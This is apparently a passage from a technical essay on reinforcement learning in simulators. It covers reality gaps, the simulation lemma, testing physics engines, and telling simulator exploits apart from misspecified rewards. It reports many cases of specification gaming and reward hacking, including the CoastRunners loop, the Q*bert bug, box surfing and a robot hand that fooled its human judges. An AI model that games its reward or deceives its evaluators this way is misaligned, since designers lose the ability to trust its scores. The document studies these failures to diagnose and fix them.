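V_train − V(π; M, R) = [V_train − V(π; M̂, R)] + [V(π; M̂, R) − V(π; M, R)]

The first bracket measures the policy's luck with those seeds, and the second measures its reality gap. Suppose a policy scores 95 on the training seeds, 93 on thousands of fresh seeds and 20 on the robot. Testing on fresh seeds reveals only 2 of the 75 points the policy loses between training and the robot.

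The comparison with overfitting fails here because fresh seeds come from the same simulator as the old ones and share its flaws, whereas the new sales in the house-price example come from the real market. A policy that gains energy from a bad time step will gain it from any starting position that allows the same movement. The swarm experiments could reveal overdesign because their new data came from real robots.

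Domain randomization lets designers hold back whole versions of a simulator. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much that can reveal. If the optimizer trains on n randomly drawn versions, with settings ξ₁ to ξₙ, it maximizes the average

Ĵₙ(π) = (1/n) Σ V(π; M̂(ξᵢ), R)

instead of J(π), the average over all possible versions. The *simulation optimization bias* is

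E[max over π of Ĵₙ(π)] − max over π of J(π)

and it is never negative. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the choice of versions as the source of error.

To illustrate the bias, Muratore and colleagues imagine someone in a catapult on either Mars or Venus who must set the spring for the lowest possible flight without knowing which planet they are on. In a simplified version, the planets are equally likely, the best setting is 0 on Mars and 1 on Venus, and the loss is the square of the distance from the best setting. The lowest average loss across both planets is 0.25, at a setting of 0.5. Optimizing for a single sampled planet gives that planet's best setting and an estimated loss of 0, so the bias is 0.25. With n samples, the bias averages 0.25/n, which is less than 0.01 for 30 samples.

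Nobody can calculate the bias directly for a real robot task, because that would require the best policy over all versions. Muratore and colleagues' training method, SPOTA, instead estimates how much a policy falls short of the best one:

1. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators.
2. It trains several reference policies, each on a new set, using the candidate as the starting point.
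3. It compares the candidate with each reference policy in that reference policy's own simulators, with the same starting positions and noise.
4. If the candidate might lose by more than a chosen amount, it starts again with more simulators.

Each reference policy has an advantage because it trained in the simulators used for the comparison, so the estimate of the candidate's shortfall tends to be too high. The test is therefore conservative, as long as the optimizer finds good reference policies.

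The researchers tried their policies on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained in a single simulator had succeeded in simulation but failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Policies trained with randomization mostly worked, including those from an older method that doesn't estimate the shortfall, so the trials are better evidence for randomization than for the estimate.

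All the policies had a larger reality gap on the pole, which the researchers attributed to effects their simulator left out, such as a badly worn plastic gear. They acknowledged that their estimate assumes the real machine falls within the range of simulated versions, which nobody can guarantee. A follow-up method in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) uses scores from the real system to adjust that range.

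### Where the policy goes

A policy's actions determine which states come next, so training can move it into parts of the simulator that nobody has checked. In many prediction problems, by contrast, the program's answers don't affect which cases it gets next. For example, a program that predicts house prices doesn't usually determine which houses people sell.

The reality gap can be written as a sum over these states. Let u(s, a) be how much better the simulator's next state is than the real one after action a in state s, measured by the real score the policy would go on to collect from there. If a stumbling robot would fall in reality and earn nothing more, but the simulator keeps it upright in a state worth another 60 points, then u is 60. For any policy,

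V(π; M̂, R) − V(π; M, R) = E[γu(s₀, a₀) + γ²u(s₁, a₁) + …]

where the average is over the policy's rollouts in the simulator. This has the same form as a total reward. An optimizer can therefore increase the gap by returning again and again to states where the simulator is too generous.

The *simulation lemma* limits how large the gap can be. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version based on work by Kearns and Singh (2002). If each step earns between 0 and 1 point and γ is less than 1, then

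|V(π; M̂, R) − V(π; M, R)| ≤ [2γ/(1 − γ)²] × D

D is the average difference between the simulated and real probabilities of the next state, taken over the states and actions that π reaches in the simulator. Earlier steps count for more in the average. D is 0 if the simulated and real distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible score is 100 and D is multiplied by 19,800. If D is 0.001, the gap is at most about 20 points. Designers might measure an error that small on recordings of ordinary walking. But if training produces a policy that spends 1% of its simulated time in states where the simulator is completely wrong, D is at least 0.01. The lemma's limit then rises to at least 198 points, which rules nothing out because the gap can never exceed 100.

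This limit is loose, which is part of the problem. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the tightest possible limit, which grows more slowly than the error in the simulator's transitions. But that error still needs to be small in every state the policy visits.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two other forms of the lemma. One, like Wagenmaker and colleagues' bound, uses the largest error over all states and actions, which is hard to measure in practice. The other uses the average error on recorded data and adds a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the recordings, so its guarantee weakens as training changes the policy. This fits the ANYmal audit, in which the policies that fell had moved much further from the recorded walking than the policy that usually stayed upright.

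The lemma has some practical use, because designers can see which states a finished policy visits in the simulator. They can then measure the real machine in those states, or notice that the states are physically impossible. They have to repeat the check after further training. A large error in a visited state doesn't prove exploitation, since the error may lower the score or leave it unchanged.

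### A circuit that depended on its chip

Testing on real hardware removes the simulator's errors, but a search can still exploit quirks of the particular hardware. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit directly on a chip with reconfigurable connections. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. It could use 100 cells in a corner of the chip, and each cell normally performs a simple logical operation. Thompson gave it no clock or outside components for timing the signal, although the tones' cycles were about 100,000 times longer than a cell's response time.

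A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. The evolutionary algorithm kept a population of 50, tested each circuit on the chip for five seconds and ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The score rewarded any difference between the average voltages for the two tones. Thompson's earlier attempts had failed because they scored only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, which gave evolution no small improvements to build on. He also had to adjust the score because useless circuits that just copied the input to the output could earn points from small effects in the measuring equipment.

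The final circuit worked perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. It used only 32 cells, and some had no connection through which they could affect the output. Yet when he held these cells at a constant value, the circuit worked less well, and in one case much less well. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. A designer working with a standard logic diagram would have assumed these cells did nothing.

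The chip's temperature had stayed between about 26°C and 36°C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly only in that range. It made errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, though another circuit from the final population worked almost perfectly there. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance in the new position.

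The circuit really did the task on the chip used to test it, so this was not simulator exploitation. But using the design on many chips would mean treating one chip at one temperature as a stand-in for all of them. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This applies Jakobi's idea to real hardware by varying the things a design should not depend on.

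### Searching for flaws on purpose

Designers can run their own searches for flaws. *Search-based software testing* uses an optimizer to look for inputs that make a program fail, much as Feldt proposed after his experience with the brake. A score of how close each input comes to causing a failure guides the search.

Xiao, Liu and Wang's *PHYFU* (2023) tested four physics engines, including Google's Brax and NVIDIA's Warp, with fuzzing, a related technique that feeds a program many altered inputs. Physics engines rarely crash, so the researchers needed another way to recognize a wrong result. They used the gradients these engines can calculate, which show how a small change to the starting state would change the final state. Their program slightly changed a starting state, then used the gradients to try to make the two final states match again. If the final states still differed, the gradients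 were wrong. If the final states matched but the starting states still differed, the simulated motion was wrong, because under the researchers' assumptions two different starting states can't lead to the same final state.

The program also gave priority to starting states that seemed more likely to reveal errors. In about 20 days, it found 5,932 inputs that produced wrong results. Many of these inputs may have triggered the same bug, so there may be far fewer bugs than inputs. The developers had fixed two bugs by the time the paper appeared. The checks assume no friction or chaotic motion, so passing them would provide no evidence about how well a simulator models slipping feet or gripping fingers.

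*Using RL's exploitation to debug* proposes training a reinforcement learning agent to make a robot fail. For a robot that sorts objects onto a conveyor belt, the agent would choose the objects and the belt's speed, and its reward would be the negative of the robot's reward. The proposal reports no results, but it mentions similar research on self-driving cars, called *adaptive stress testing*.

Such an agent looks for weaknesses in the robot's policy, so some of the failures it finds may be real and others may come from the simulator. To look for simulator flaws directly, designers need a score for something that can't happen in reality. For a simulated machine, one such score is

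energy at the end − energy at the start − energy supplied from outside

In a simulator without errors, a system can't gain more energy than it receives from outside. A search that maximized this excess in Sims's simulated water, counting the muscles as an outside supply, could have found the twitching before any swimmer did. It would not have found the sliding along walls in Habitat, which need not create energy.

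### When the search finds nothing

If N independent random tests reveal no flaw, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/N. A million clean tests therefore suggest that fewer than 3 in a million behaviours of the kind tested trigger a flaw. This bound is useful if the simulator's users will also choose behaviour at random, but it is of little use if an optimizer chooses it, because an optimizer can reach a one-in-a-million behaviour after a few dozen tests.

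The 3/N rule doesn't apply to a guided search, because its tests are not a random sample. A failed search is stronger evidence that there is no flaw if the search was likely to find one that existed. Suppose the designers think there is a 50% chance that their simulator contains a serious flaw. If their search would find such a flaw 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 9%. If it would find the flaw only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 44%.

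Designers can estimate this success rate by planting known errors in a copy of the simulator and counting how many the search finds. The estimate may be too high, because people plant the kinds of errors they can think of. It also applies only to one combination of optimizer, score and computing time. If a search finds nothing in 10,000 rollouts, that is weak evidence that a training run of 10 million will find nothing. A change to the reward can also make a harmless flaw worth exploiting.

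## Telling an exploited simulator from a badly specified reward

A search can return a useless policy even in a perfect simulator if the reward is misspecified, meaning that it gives high scores to the wrong behaviour. Designers need to know whether the reward or the simulator is at fault, because more accurate physics won't repair a bad reward, and a physics bug may remain after they improve the reward.

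### Splitting the loss between simulator and reward

Let R be the reward that the program computes, as before, and let R* be the reward the designer meant, which may exist only in the designer's head. The difference between a policy's simulated score and its real worth has two parts:

V(π; M̂, R) − V(π; M, R*) = [V(π; M̂, R) − V(π; M, R)] + [V(π; M, R) − V(π; M, R*)]

The first bracket is the reality gap, which measures the simulator's error. The second measures the reward's error.

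Sims ran into both simulator flaws and a badly specified reward. He scored his virtual land creatures by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve legs or snake-like movement. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead grew tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. When a pole tips over about its foot, its centre moves sideways by half its height, so a 10 m pole averages 0.5 m/s over ten seconds without any muscle power. A real pole would do the same, so the fault here was in the reward. Sims fixed it by giving each creature time to settle before scoring began.

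Suppose a falling creature scores 10 for speed in the simulator. A real copy would also score 10 for speed, but 0 for walking, so the simulator error is 0 and the reward error is 10. One of Sims's twitching swimmers, which gained energy from badly computed time steps, might also score 10 in the simulator. A real copy would hardly move, so it would score 0 under either reward. The simulator error is therefore 10 and the reward error is 0.

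Repairing a reward can open a new loophole. Krcah later evolved jumping creatures in another simulator and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but others were tall towers that scored well by standing still. He then changed the score to how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures, built from a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole, now improved on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

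### When the order changes the answer

The equation above changes the environment first and then the reward. Changing the reward first gives

V(π; M̂, R) − V(π; M, R*) = [V(π; M̂, R) − V(π; M̂, R*)] + [V(π; M̂, R*) − V(π; M, R*)]

The first bracket is the reward's error, and the second is the simulator's. The same total can be split differently between them. The table gives invented scores for four policies.

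| Policy | Simulator, R | Reality, R | Simulator, R* | Reality, R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling creature | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Twitching swimmer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Halted plane | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot that spills water | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Both orders blame the reward for the falling creature and the simulator for the swimmer, but they disagree about the other two policies.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies, but rewarded them for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the game carried on. Without the bug, an unsteered plane would probably crash. If the reward were the game's own score, a halted plane would earn little, because points come from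 destroying enemies and passing checkpoints. Fixing either the bug or the reward would therefore stop agents from earning a high reward this way.

The last policy controls a hypothetical robot that carries an open cup of water across a room. R rewards delivering the cup, R* rewards delivering the water, and simulated water never spills. The designer has to repair both the reward and the simulator, because either fault alone keeps the score high. If the designer only changes the reward to count the water, the robot still scores 10 in the simulator because the water stays in the cup. Making only the water realistic also leaves the score at 10, because the reward ignores spills.

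Averaging the two orders would assign 5 points to each fault in both cases, which would hide that the plane needs one repair and the robot needs two.

### Tests and the faults they can reveal

Designers rarely know all four scores, but they can test for particular faults.

| Test | Simulator errors it can reveal | Reward errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Run the policy in another physics engine | Those the other engine does not share | None, if the reward is the same |
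| Shorten the time step | Errors in updating motion and late detection of collisions | None |
| Check energy conservation | Energy with no physical source | None |
| Try the policy on hardware, scored by R | Those that change this policy's score | None |
| Have a person watch | Visibly impossible motion | Behaviour that scores well but misses the point |

A drop in score between physics engines is weaker evidence of exploitation than it seems. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained policies to balance a pole on a cart in three simulators: PyBullet, ODE and the equations built into the software OpenAI Gym. The table shows average scores out of 200 for 100 policies per simulator, all trained with the PPO algorithm.

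| Trained in | Tested in PyBullet | Tested in Gym | Tested in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyBullet | 195 | 26 | 13 |
| Gym | 18 | 193 | 76 |
| ODE | 23 | 118 | 195 |

The policies balanced the pole almost perfectly in the simulator they trained in, and nobody reported an exploit, but most did badly in other simulators. A suspicious policy whose score fell from 195 in PyBullet to 20 in Gym would therefore have done no worse than usual. A fairer test is to run ordinary policies in both engines and check whether the suspicious policy's score drops much more than theirs.

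The two versions of a task can also differ in more than their physics. In a task with a four-legged "ant", most of the numbers the policy observed in PyBullet were dummy values, whereas in MuJoCo they carried real information. One group of policies averaged 2,012 points in PyBullet and −1,407 in MuJoCo. Unfamiliar observations alone could cause a drop that large.

Shortening the time step is a more specific test. In the earlier example of a weight on a spring, with ω = 10 and no drag, the energy grew about sevenfold in a second with steps of 0.02 seconds. It grows by a factor of 2.7 with steps of 0.01 seconds, and 1.1 with steps of 0.001 seconds. A twitching swimmer would lose most of its advantage with shorter steps, while a falling creature would score about the same. The policy should still choose actions at the same intervals, or the test would change its behaviour as well as the physics.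 Shorter steps can't reveal a wrong mass or a wrong formula, like the one that let carbon atoms share a point.

The falling creature also passes an energy check, because it only uses the energy it had from standing upright.

A hardware trial scored with the same reward measures V(π; M, R). Comparing this with the simulated score gives the reality gap but no information about R*. Someone who built one of Sims's towers and measured its speed as it fell would find that it closely matched the speed in the simulator. They would need a different measure or a person's judgment to show that the reward was bad.

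Krcah's creatures seemed from their scores to be a great success, until he watched them and saw that they were somersaulting. Sometimes the observer has to be an expert. Lehman and colleagues describe a search by Schoenauer for underground rock layouts that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions. The results scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert rejected them as chaotic piles of rock.

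People who judge an agent's behavior can also be fooled. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot hand that learned from people's judgments of how well it grasped an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. In effect, the reward R depended on what people could see through that camera, and it still differed from R*. A second camera would probably have shown that the hand wasn't grasping the object.

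### Measuring the reward's error on its own

Pan and colleagues isolated reward errors by scoring each policy with two rewards in the same simulator. They trained the policies on a faulty reward, the proxy, and treated the other as the true reward. The study covered nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood sugar control and Riverraid.

They distinguished three kinds of error. A *misweighted* reward counts the right things in the wrong proportions, such as too small a penalty for sharp acceleration. A reward with an *ontological* error uses the wrong quantity to measure the right idea, such as the average speed of cars instead of their travel time. A reward with an error of *scope* covers too small an area or period, such as traffic on the highway but not on side streets.

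In one traffic task, a policy controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but also the average travel time.

Average speed and average travel time can both rise when a car doesn't merge, as in this invented example. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 drive at 28 m/s and take 107 seconds to cover 3 km. If it stays on the ramp for an hour, the others drive at 30 m/s and take 100 seconds. The average speed while it waits rises to 28.6 m/s, but the average travel time rises to at least 267 seconds.

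The true reward fell as networks grew for five of the nine faulty rewards, and for four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size. With the other four faulty rewards, more capable policies didn't lower the true reward, so a wrong reward doesn't always lead to bad behaviour.

The faulty and true rewards usually had a strong positive correlation, even when optimizing the faulty reward reduced the true one. The correlation was lower for fully trained policies than for policies early in training. Designers who compared the two rewards only on early policies could therefore be too confident in the faulty one.

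This experiment measures V(π; M̂, R) − V(π; M̂, R*), the reward's error inside the simulator. It doesn't show how the same policies would affect real traffic.

### Games without an outside world

The decomposition needs a real environment M, which a video game may not have, but this causes no difficulty if the game works as its makers intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored 20% more than human players on average. The researchers had assumed that points would reflect progress in the race, so the fault was in the reward.

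Q\*bert is harder to classify. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used a simple evolutionary algorithm to train neural networks on the Atari version. One network completed the first level in a way that stopped the game from advancing to the second. The cubes blinked, and the player hopped around collecting points until time ran out. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million, although the game's counter returns to zero after 99,999.

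The exploit was unreliable. Over 30 test games, which differed in how long the player stood idle at the start, the network averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050. These figures are consistent with the network triggering the bug in about 8 games and scoring a few thousand points in the others. The best networks from two other training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points.

Whether this counts as simulator exploitation depends on which version of Q\*bert is the target. The network played in an emulator, a program that imitates an Atari console. If the target is the original arcade machine, the Atari version is an imperfect copy of it. BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reports that Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade game, didn't think the arcade version would behave this way. If the target is the Atari console, the answer depends on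 whether the bug is in the emulator or in the game cartridge. In a forum thread started by LS650 (2018), one player suspected the emulator, while another remembered seeing the blinking cubes once on a real console. A third suggested that an enemy's position overwrites the timer that should end the level, but had not tested this. These sources are weak and leave the question open.

If the emulator is the target, M̂ = M, so there is no simulator error. The reward is wrong only if the designer wanted something other than points, such as completed levels. Krakovna and colleagues note that for researchers who use Atari games to compare learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent wins through a loophole.

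Chrabaszcz and colleagues' algorithm also found a trick in which the player jumps off the pyramid and lures an enemy into following. According to the BBC, killing the enemy earned enough points for another life, so the player could repeat the jump. If so, the game followed its rules and the fault was in using points as the reward. Lehman and colleagues write that the game failed to count the jump as a lost life, which would be a bug.

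### Surfing on boxes

Hide-and-seek raises a similar question about physics. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. After a preparation period, the hiders earned a point at each step if they were all out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts from boxes. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the arena.

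After 380 million games, the seekers began to move boxes to the locked ramps, climb on top and "surf" to the hiders' forts. They could do this because the program moved an agent by applying a force to it even when it wasn't touching the ground. If a seeker held on to the box beneath it, the force moved them both. Ignoring friction with the floor, their acceleration was

F / (m_agent + m_box)

A person on a real box can't do this. To push forwards, they have to push back on the box with their feet, and the two forces cancel for the person and box together.

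Most of the tests above would miss this error. Another physics engine with the same movement rule would also allow surfing, and shorter time steps would not prevent it. An energy check would pass if it counted the agent's movement force as an outside source of energy. A momentum check would catch the error, because the agent and box speed up even though nothing outside pushes them.

It is also unclear whether the researchers wanted to prevent surfing. Baker and colleagues present it as one of six stages of increasingly complex strategy, but they also list it among "unwanted behaviors" that exploit small inaccuracies in the environment. Bowen Baker called it "exciting" in Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. If M is the game as the team programmed it, surfing is good play. But Baker and colleagues also argue that competition can produce skills relevant to people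 in a physical world. For that purpose, M is a world with ordinary physics, and surfing is simulator exploitation. The forts are better evidence for this argument because agents could build them without impossible movement.

Other tricks in the same game had different causes. Packt Hub, summarizing the project, reports that some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly unless the reward discouraged them from leaving the arena. Baker and colleagues subtracted 10 points from any agent that went too far outside. Pan and colleagues call the endless running reward hacking, but Baker and colleagues list it among the environment's inaccuracies. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a wall around the arena would also have stopped it. Some hiders used errors in the contact physics to remove the ramps from the arena, which a penalty on where the hiders went would not prevent.

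### One category or two

Lehman and colleagues put the falling creatures and GenProg's empty lists under "misspecified fitness functions", and the twitching swimmers and Q\*bert under "unintended debugging". Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind combine both categories under *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the literal terms of a task without achieving the intended result. In one of their examples, a simulated robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It turned the red block upside down. In another, a bug in the physics let a simulated walker hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

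They treat an exploited simulator and a badly specified reward alike because they count the training environment, along with the reward, as part of the task specification. In their view, the bug matters less than the designer's false assumption about how the simulator works. They argue that designers make similar assumptions about the real world. For example, a traffic management system might exploit a security hole in the road network's software, with no simulator involved.

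The combined category is useful for studying what optimizers do with any gap between a task as written and as intended. It also covers cases such as the halted plane without dividing the fault between the simulator and the reward. But an engineer can't use it to work out what to repair, or whether a real trial scored by the same reward would reveal the problem. Lehman and colleagues' distinction is more useful for that, as long as the engineer can say what the target environment is.

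Changing the reward and correcting the simulator also fix different problems. Sims could have subtracted points for rapid twitching, much as the ANYmal researchers penalized violent motion. This might have produced better swimmers, but the simulator would still have added energy to any fast movement that escaped the penalty, and it would still have computed the wrong speeds for swimmers that didn't exploit the flaw. Correcting the physics removes the error for every policy and every reward. It would not have fixed the problem of the falling creatures, because they would have scored just as well in a perfect simulator.

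OpenAI's suggestions for CoastRunners all concern the reward: learning from human demonstrations, asking people to judge the agent's play, and using other racing games to infer what players normally want. Human judges might also have marked down the twitching swimmers for moving impossibly fast. The search would then have avoided the bug without anyone finding it, and the bug would still have been in the simulator when the next project used it.
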